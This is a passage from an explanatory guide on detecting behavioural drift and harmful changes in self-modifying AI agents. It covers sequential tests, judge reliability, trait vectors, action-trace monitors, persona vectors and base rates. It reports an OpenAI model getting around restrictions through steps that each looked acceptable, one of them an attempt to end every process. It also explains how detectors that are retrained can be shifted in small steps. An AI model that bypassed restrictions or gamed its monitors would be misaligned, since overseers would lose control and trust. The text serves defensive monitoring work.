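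Ordinary significance tests do not control false alarms over repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so a team that runs one every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Li measured the effect on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed. Repeating a z-test on a rolling window, a common practice, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

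Sequential tests solve this by treating monitoring as a bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes it on the agent having changed. In the shop's case, each violation could double the money and each task without a violation could multiply it by 0.96/0.98. If the true rate is still 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the shop raises an alarm at 20 units, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks. Statisticians call the bettor's money an e-value. The guarantee also holds if an auditor chooses each new test based on earlier results, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains.

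A single bet is slow to detect a late change. A batch with 4 violations multiplies the bettor's money by about 0.28, so after ten such batches the bettor has about three millionths of a unit left and needs a long run of violations to recover. The cumulative sum test in effect starts a new bet with every batch and follows whichever is doing best. A score of 8 corresponds to a bet that has grown to about 300 units. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general result that an alarm at 1/α units gives an average run length of at least 1/α, which is where the figure of 300 batches comes from. This guarantee is weaker than the single bet's, because a cumulative sum monitor that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm.

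Testing several metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking one metric repeatedly does. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate among the tests. With twelve bets, each would have to reach 240 units instead of 20. Every test then takes longer to detect drift, so it is better to monitor a few well-chosen metrics.

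The usual null hypothesis, that behaviour has not changed at all, is too strict for a self-modifying system. Because the system keeps changing, a test for any change will eventually raise a justified alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a tolerance to a sequential test, so that it raises an alarm only when behaviour has moved by more than a chosen amount. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, the test needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change.

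### The Agent Stability Index

Some proposals combine many measures into a single score. The best specified is the Agent Stability Index, which has twelve measures in four groups. *Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) presents the index for systems of several cooperating agents.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
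| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of tools, settings of tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Stability of output length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

Rath scales each measure from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is the weighted sum of the group averages, with three measures in each group. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions. An index below 0.75 for three windows in a row triggers an alarm.

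The published results come from a simulation, not from deployed agents. In 847 simulated workflows, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and drifted systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions about drift, so they can't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it. The paper discloses the simulation but also refers to "our data" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which could mislead a hurried reader into citing the percentages as empirical findings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) already presents the index as a framework for quantifying drift.

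The weights also let large failures go unnoticed. Each measure counts for at most 0.10 of the total, so if one falls to zero while the others stay perfect, the index is still at least 0.90. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fall to zero, the index is 0.80 and there is no alarm. If either tool use or coordination collapses completely, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. In practice the other measures would not be perfect, and the simulated systems started at about 0.94, but a single measure could still collapse without an alarm.

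Like any comparison with a baseline, the index can also fall because an agent has improved. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for a profile of separate scores rather than a single ranking, because one model can be more accurate than another but also more easily swayed by users. For a drift alarm, a profile also shows the person on duty where to start looking.

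The short baseline is another weakness. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of interactions has a 67% chance of breaking none in its first 20, so the baseline would usually contain no example of the behaviour the shop cares about. Those first interactions may also be the least typical, because the agent is only beginning to fill its memory.

### Detecting a change from outputs alone

The shop may want to know whether its provider has replaced the underlying model, but it can usually examine the model only through its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a way to detect a change using few tokens. At temperature zero, a model should nearly always begin its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For some prompts, however, the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the first token varies between runs. A tiny change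 in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

The method sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that return more than one result. It then samples each selected prompt 50 times as a reference. A later check needs only 15 requests, three for each of five prompts, and each request returns one token. The method calculates the total variation distance between the old and new answers for each prompt, then averages the five distances.

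The test needs several prompts because it takes only three samples from each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will return the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, which looks like a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. The method's AUC was 0.90. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the same cost, about $2.20 a year for hourly checks, the next-best method that uses only outputs reached 0.61. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87. The AUC alone does not determine the false-alarm rate, which also depends on the threshold the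 user chooses.

They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Most of the others had no independent confirmation. The method doesn't work everywhere, since about a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a wider survey had no suitable prompts.

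A test this sensitive works best on the bare model, without the agent's instructions and memory. If the shop ran it on the whole agent, almost any new note could change the first token. On the bare model, a positive result means that the provider has changed something, but the change may not matter to customers.

Zhou and colleagues address the opposite case, where the monitor reads ordinary text from a working system and nobody knows in advance what might change. At each step, a classifier or a language model uses past data to guess what is new, for instance that clinical notes have become vaguer, and turns the guess into a scoring function f. The monitor applies f to the next text, Xₜ, and to a calibration set of m older texts, Z₁ to Zₘ. The return on the bet is

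rₜ = f(Xₜ) − (1/m) Σ f(Zᵢ)

so the bettor gains when the new text fits the guess better than the old texts do. The monitor has to choose f before it sees Xₜ and without using the calibration set, since otherwise it could find patterns in noise and bet on them.

On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe in clinical use, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. The proof covers only the limit of a very large calibration set, but 30 texts were enough to control false alarms in the experiments. The main drawback for a self-modifying agent is that the stream reflects both the agent's behaviour and what users ask, so an alarm could mean either behavioural drift or data drift.

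### How reliable are model judges?

To count the shop's violations, each conversation must be checked for broken rules. With 200 conversations per version, another language model, known as a judge, often does this, and its errors affect the count. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. If 2% of conversations actually break a rule, it will flag about 5 in 200. If an update to the judge makes it wrongly flag 3% of clean conversations, it will flag about 9, and the agent will appear to have become much worse even though it hasn't changed.

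Judges also vary from run to run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the same as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Repeating the scoring reduces this noise but not a judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that judges gave consistent scores across runs, but each erred in its own direction. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, so a judge may look more reliable only because somebody lowered the temperature.

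A constant bias is less harmful when measuring drift than when measuring absolute quality, because it affects the old and new versions alike. It becomes a problem if the agent changes in a way that interacts with the bias. For example, if a judge favours long answers, an agent that learns to write longer ones will seem to improve.

Some reliability statistics do not measure how reliable the judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and got 0.5223. Verdicts with no scoring errors gave 0.5231. The coefficient mainly reflected the answers being scored, so its value, high or low, would have been no reason to trust or replace the judge. A better check compares the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same conversations.

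### When the judge changes

A provider may update the judge as well as the agent's model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent case in which GPT-4o evaluated a self-adapting agent. In May 2026, eight runs showed a clear coupling between evaluator and agent, with an average strength of 1.18. In June, the coupling was exactly zero in all eight runs with the same protocol and dated model name. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. This is only one case, and a technical fault might also produce an exact zero in every run, although the paper reports a check of the protocol and the endpoint.

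Planned updates are easier to study. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set, but on a broader pool the difference was too small to be sure of. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. The model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the failure.

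Zhang and Yang distinguish three problems that need different remedies. If all scores have shifted by a similar amount, a correction formula can restore comparability. If the order of the items has changed, no formula can recover it, so the new judge has to score the old items again. If the judge hardly distinguishes between items any more, nobody should use it for that task. They propose first testing every new judge on a few reference items, with about 200 calls in total, a small effort compared with months of misleading scores. The reference items have to come from the judge's own field, because the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews. Three updates are too few to establish how common each problem is. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on four datasets, and by Zhang and Yang's account only one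 step, from a very small model to a slightly larger one, robustly improved accuracy.

To catch unannounced updates to the judge, Li mixes old items with human scores, called anchors, into the stream of new work. The agent can't affect the anchors, since both the texts and the human scores are fixed, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. One betting test monitors the anchors and another monitors the agent's work. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, Li attributes the change to the judge.

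The experiments used an actual switch between two Gemini models, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, but took about 500 items to do so. With 50 anchors and a check every twenty items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A classical test related to the cumulative sum test, calibrated to a similar false-alarm rate, detected the switch in 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

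A harsher judge is a more serious problem because it makes a healthy agent look worse. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the rule returned the correct verdict, "judge", in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. The agent had also become worse in half of these runs, and Li still counted "judge" as correct there. This is defensible, since scores from a changed judge are weak evidence about the agent. But in those runs, a team that dismissed the alarm because of this verdict would miss a real decline.

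After a judge alarm, the shop still has to find out whether its agent has drifted. If it kept the conversations from the original version's probe runs, it can have the new judge score both those and the latest ones, so that both counts come from the same judge. If it kept only the old scores, it needs to run the original version again to make that comparison, which may no longer be possible.

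## How unusual changes and actions are detected

A drift test needs batches of tasks, so it is slow to detect a single disastrous change. If the shop's agent adds an instruction to email customers' card details to an outside address, the shop has to find that edit before the next run of the probe set.

An anomaly is a single edit, action or internal state that is unusual given a model of what is normal. For an event e in a context c, this means

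p(e | c) < ε

where p is the probability that the model of normal assigns to the event and ε is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The context often decides the matter. A $900 refund is ordinary for a television and very strange for a mug, so a detector that ignores the product will either miss the second or flag the first.

Drift can occur without a single anomaly. When the shop's agent went from refunding 10% of damaged items immediately to refunding 25%, each refund looked like thousands of earlier ones, so only a test over many conversations could show the change. The agent can also produce an anomaly without drifting, for example by misplacing a decimal point and refunding $3,000 instead of $30 while treating every other customer as before.

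Unusual events are not necessarily harmful. The agent's repair of its faulty date calculation was unusual but good, while an edit that raises the refund limit may look like routine maintenance. Many detectors therefore look for events that resemble known harm instead of rare events. These detectors need labelled examples of harm, unlike those that only model normal behaviour, and they may miss kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

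### Scoring edits with a trait vector

The simplest detector searches each edit for suspicious words. It copes badly with context, because "never reveal credentials" and "send me the credentials" share the word that matters. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score the meaning of an edit instead. They use a text embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The trait they measure is an agent's tendency to seek sensitive data, such as passwords. The method works as follows:

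1. Embed the skill file before and after the edit, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Subtract the "before" vector from the "after" vector and scale the difference to length 1. The result, d, is the direction in which the edit moved the file's meaning.
3. Label each edit in a training set with a number y, from −1 (much more protective of data) to +1 (much more data-seeking), and fit a ridge regression that predicts y from d. The regression's coefficients form the trait vector, w.
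4. Score a new edit as d · w + b, where b is the regression's constant.

Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − dᵢ · w − b)² + λ|w|²

The second term penalises large coefficients. It is needed because the embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, produces 4,096 numbers per text, and an ordinary regression with that many coefficients could fit a few dozen labels perfectly without capturing the trait.

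Suppose each text's vector has only two numbers, and the file's vector is (1, 0) before the edit and (0.8, 0.6) after it. The difference is (−0.2, 0.6), and dividing it by its length, 0.63, gives a d of about (−0.32, 0.95). If w is (0.1, 0.4) and b is zero, the score is −0.03 + 0.38 = 0.35, and the positive sign means the edit made the skill more data-seeking.

Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and wrote an edited version of each that clearly raised or lowered the trait. For five of the files they wrote one version of each kind, which made 68 pairs. They labelled some pairs themselves and had Claude Opus 4.6 label the others, then reviewed its labels. To test the method, they predicted each pair's label from a regression fitted to the other 67.

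The trait vector got the sign right for 62 of the 68 edits (91.2%). The six wrong scores were all near zero, which indicates low confidence. Signature rules, which matched verbs such as "extract" near terms for sensitive data, got 63.2% right, partly because no rule applied to 14 of the edits. GPT-5.4, simply asked to judge each edit, got all 68 right.

The perfect score suggests that these edits were easy to detect. They were also synthetic and covered one trait in files from one collection. More seriously, every edit changed the trait, so the test included no harmless edits such as a corrected typo or a new product code. Leshin and colleagues expect the vast majority of real edits to be harmless, and their experiment can't show how many of those the trait vector would flag.

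They did run the system on a live Hermes agent. The system assigned its highest score to an edit that gave a skill extensive functions for logging in to remote machines and setting up virtual machines. A reviewer would want to see this edit, but it may well have been legitimate.

Leshin and colleagues argue that a trait vector is still worth using despite GPT-5.4's result, because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit. A language model judge's verdicts can vary between runs or change when its provider updates it. They recommend a language model when an irreversible decision depends on the score. The two also work well together, with the vector scoring every edit and the model checking the ones the vector flags.

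Leshin and colleagues propose summing the scores of all a file's edits to estimate its current level of the trait. This is less convincing, because step 2 gives every edit the same length, however small it was. Suppose one edit adds a long instruction to collect passwords, with a score of 0.3, and ten small edits then remove it piece by piece, with scores of −0.3 each. The file is back where it started, but its total is −2.7, which would make it look unusually safe. Embedding the current file and the original and scoring that single difference would avoid this particular error.

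Their formula for an agent's overall risk has a similar weakness. It weights each skill by how often the agent uses it, so that many rarely used skills don't push the total towards 100%. As a result, a skill with a 50% chance of leaking data adds almost nothing to the total if the agent uses it once in 10,000 calls, though a reviewer would surely want to know about it.

The paper leaves resistance to evasion for future work. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, evasion does not require intent. A gate that rejects high-scoring edits still lets through harmful ones whose wording happens to give them a low score. A trait vector therefore can't replace a gate that runs the changed agent and observes what it does.

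### Monitoring actions

An edit that looks harmless can still lead to harmful actions, so the shop also has to monitor what its agent does. *TraceAegis* (2025) labels an agent's execution path, the sequence of steps it takes, as normal or abnormal. It uses only the agent's tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order. A gateway can record these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which the owner may want to keep confidential.

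Detectors of this kind usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, and recall R, the share of real cases that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis scored above 0.94, but TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. This requirement makes it a poor fit for an agent that writes its own workflows, because a new workflow has no template until somebody makes one.

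The order and purpose of the steps matter as much as the steps themselves. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first turned each step into a vector, averaged the vectors and looked for sequences with an unusual average. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because averaging dilutes a single bad step, which contributes only a twentieth of the average in a sequence of twenty. Comparing the sequence with the agent's task raised the score to about 0.82, since reading the payroll file is normal for an agent that prepares payslips but suspicious for one that answers questions about lamps. This version still ignored the order of the steps, which the final design takes into account.

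*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell anomalous sequences of agent actions from normal ones, and trained a specialised model that did better. This model checks an agent's progress at intervals and can stop the agent before its next step. Its training examples came from deliberately corrupting correct sequences, so natural failures may look different.

AI companies have reached the same view about sequences from experience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can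 pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. The comparison is imprecise because the post gives no detection rate and a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way. The severity ratings are also debatable, since one missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted users more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

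*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes three measures that Google DeepMind uses to assess its monitors. Coverage is the share of agent traffic that a monitor sees, recall is the share of misaligned behaviour in that traffic that it catches, and time-to-response is how long a person or system takes to react. Multiplying coverage by recall gives the share of all misbehaviour caught. A monitor that sees 80% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misbehaviour there catches 72% overall, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in the traffic it doesn't see. Recall is hard to measure in real use because nobody has a list of the cases that the monitor missed, so a company has to plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches.

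Shah and Flynn give no values for these measures, but they report that a prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and passed its findings to people. Most flagged events came from an agent that misunderstood its task or was too eager to complete it, with no adversarial intent. Such events can still do damage, and Shah and Flynn give the example of unintentional data deletion. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* reported that the company had built monitors into agents it uses internally and was still improving the monitors' quality, coverage and efficiency.

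The prototype reviews tasks after the fact, which Shah and Flynn consider adequate for low-risk, easily reversed actions. For the most dangerous actions, they want a monitor that acts before the agent does. Delayed detection can matter even in ordinary business. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

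Srikumar and Nguyen argue that most companies lack the infrastructure for this monitoring, partly because of its cost. They cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations and once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on what the first flagged. For instance, if the first check adds 0.5% and passes 2% of the traffic to one that costs 23%, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or about 1%. However, harmful cases that the first check misses never reach the second. If each catches 95% of the harmful cases that reach it, the pair catches about 90%. Checking long sequences of actions may also cost more than checking single outputs.

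It is hard to reduce the human attention that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in operations centres report burnout. They recommend monitoring each agent according to its risk rather than recording every reasoning step and tool call. Recording less saves money, but investigators can't later replay a change if its full request wasn't stored. It makes more sense for an agent that summarises meetings than for one that edits its own payment tools.

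### Trait directions inside a model

When an update changes a model's weights, there is no text for a reviewer to read or an embedding model to encode. But when the model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Some traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, much as the data-seeking trait corresponded to a direction among text embeddings.

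Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea, persona vectors, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works. For a trait such as sycophancy, researchers write one set of prompts that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it. The model answers questions under both, and a judge discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the answers that remain, and subtract:

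v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the average for the sycophantic answers, h⁻ is the average for the others and v is the persona vector. To check that v is related to sycophancy, researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes. If the answers become more flattering, v influences the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, so a company can produce a new detector quickly.

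To monitor training, a company can save the model at regular intervals and run each checkpoint on the same neutral prompts. If u is the persona vector scaled to length 1 and hₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k, then

Δₖ = (hₖ − h₀) · u

shows how far training has moved the model towards the trait. The 2025 work found that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it is narrow if all the data concern one subject.

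A particularly worrying shift of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns from, say, harmful medical advice may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect it with seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the shift along each direction every ten training steps. They used four datasets to learn how the seven shifts related to the rate of misaligned answers, then used the shifts to predict that rate on three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its actual rate exceeded 6%.

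| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations, whatever its direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-direction monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. However, the monitor gave advance warning in only 4 of 24 dangerous runs. In 16 it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold, and in the other four it did so afterwards. Its main benefit is that it uses far fewer resources than questioning the model at length every ten steps.

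Harmless training can also move a model a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe advice in reply to the same questions. In LLaMA, the safe advice caused 72% as much movement as the dangerous advice. The monitor mostly distinguished the two by the pattern of movement across all seven directions. It flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

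*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests why measuring a model's change along a single direction can mislead. It compared 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned for a different trait. About half of each version's shift lay along an axis shared by all 24, apparently a general effect of fine-tuning. With that axis removed, traits with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring for people and acquiring resources, were no more opposed inside the model than random pairs of traits. A rise along an "evil" direction could therefore partly reflect fine-tuning of any kind.

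*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure can't extract a direction for some traits. A direction also becomes less useful if training works against it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to penalise movement along a trait direction, which failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. The paper's own method is stricter, removing a set of directions outright, and it still worked after a second pass through the training data. Even so, it seems prudent to reserve at least some directions for detection and keep them out of training.

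### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A trait direction can reveal only a trait that somebody thought to measure. Model diffing compares the internal representations of two models to find how they differ. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), it does not in principle require knowing what to look for.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this to GPT-4o at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable subject or style. The researchers ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen. They strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original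 model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, then read the texts that most activated the ten most influential features.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. An increase in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the training data was bad, whereas the behavioural test found no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

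This is good evidence that internal changes can be visible before a standard test detects anything. But Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved. They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since the bad behaviour was known and easy to provoke, and the training was short. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to pick it out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified by hand the features that had changed most in other models. Most had no apparent connection with alignment, and many concerned the structure of a conversation or a prompt.

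Narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as instilling false facts about baking. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference pointed to the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference for a baking model into words, they got terms such as "culinary". When they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote recipes in reply to unrelated questions.

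An agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and could also ask the two models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. In cases like these, comparing activations can reveal roughly what a weight update was about, even though the update has no readable diff like a text file's.

The traces faded quickly as the training data became more varied. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened them considerably, and the agent usually failed when there were equal amounts of both. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and warn that narrowly trained models are poor stand-ins for real products. Cursor's Composer learns from many users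 working on many projects, so its updates would probably leave faint traces at best.

It is also unclear whether looking inside the model is always worth the effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with an improved baseline in which a language model describes the differences in behaviour. The baseline did about as well and usually found more general differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports results similar to those of Minder and colleagues without using an agent to question the models, although it compared its scores with published ones rather than repeating the full set of tests. Methods that read activations also need access to the model's internals. The shop rents its model and sees only the answers, so it would have to rely on its provider or compare outputs.

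### Why most alarms are false

A detector can perform very well in tests and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful changes are rare. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 edits in a year, 10 of them harmful. The shop's detector flags 95% of harmful edits (its sensitivity) and 2% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
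| Harmless edits | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The shop gets about 209 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. In general, if a share p of edits is harmful, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

which is 4.5% here. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this figure. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

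The same arithmetic applies to the monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested. In their data, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, so about 98% of the monitor's alarms were correct. If one checkpoint in a thousand were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The shop's detector classifies 98% of the edits correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly.

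A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. At ten minutes per edit, reviewing the 209 alarms takes about 35 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000 edits. But a reviewer who has dismissed twenty alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

The shop can increase the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only on the edits that matter most. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful edits are among the 1,000 that affect payments or customer data. The same detector would raise about 27 alarms on these edits, of which 7 or 8 would be real. The other 9,000 edits still contain two harmful ones, so they need at least a less intensive form of monitoring.

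The shop could also have a language model check each alarm. If the model correctly confirmed 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, about 19 alarms would remain, 9 of them real. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true, because a harmless edit that mentions passwords in an unusual way could easily confuse both.

### Freezing or retraining the detector

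All these error rates describe a detector when it was tested. As the system changes, its operators can freeze the detector or retrain it, much like choosing between a frozen and a rolling baseline.

Suppose the shop flags any refund more than three standard deviations above the average. Refunds have averaged $30 with a standard deviation of $10, so the limit is $60. Then the shop starts selling furniture, the agent learns to handle it, and ordinary $80 refunds raise alarms. If the shop retrains the detector every week on the previous four weeks of refunds, the limit rises and the alarms soon stop.

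But suppose the shop keeps selling the same goods and the agent becomes more generous, raising its average refund by $2 a week. In week 30, the average over the previous four weeks is $85, and the retrained detector's limit is about $115. A refund of $100, seven standard deviations above the original average, now passes as normal. A frozen detector would have flagged it, but it would also flag every refund for a sofa.

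Telling these two cases apart requires information from outside the refund data, such as the new product list. Retraining also lets an attacker, or an agent whose rewards favour large refunds, move the limit in small steps.

A detector that stays fixed after calibration can also miss dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on models whose fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights, then applied it unchanged to models whose fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. The share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from 1.8% to more than 21%. On a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that was new to the monitor, it missed all of them, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model's own data. The worst case was a model that was already misaligned when monitoring began. The monitor failed to detect the problem, and recalibration did not make it reliable.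 One likely reason is that it measures change from the starting point, which was already bad in this case.

Some parts of a detector become outdated faster than others. In the test with fully fine-tuned models, the monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones most of the time, and its main problem was a wrong threshold. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from a very early stage of a model's training could still steer the finished model, even though the directions had shifted considerably. These results suggest keeping the definition of the harmful trait fixed and recalibrating only the threshold, using examples that people have checked. This approach works less well for a detector that models only normal behaviour, because it has no separate definition of harm to keep fixed.

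The shop can at least make retraining safer. It can keep a collection of events known to be harmful and reject any new detector that fails to flag them. It can leave events under a change still awaiting review out of the training data, and record each new version of the detector in the audit trail. It can also run the old detector alongside the new one for a while. Events that only the old detector flags may reflect either legitimate learning or drift, so a person should review a sample of them. If there are 300 such events a week and a reviewer finds nothing wrong in a random 50, up to about 6% of the 300, or 18 events, could still be harmful.

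## Tracing a drift to its cause and undoing it

Once a reviewer confirms that an alarm is real, the shop has to find which of its agent's changes caused the drift. The audit trail lists the candidates, which are all the changes since the last version that behaved well. If the shop has also kept the versions, it can rerun them to see which ones misbehave.

### Searching the version history

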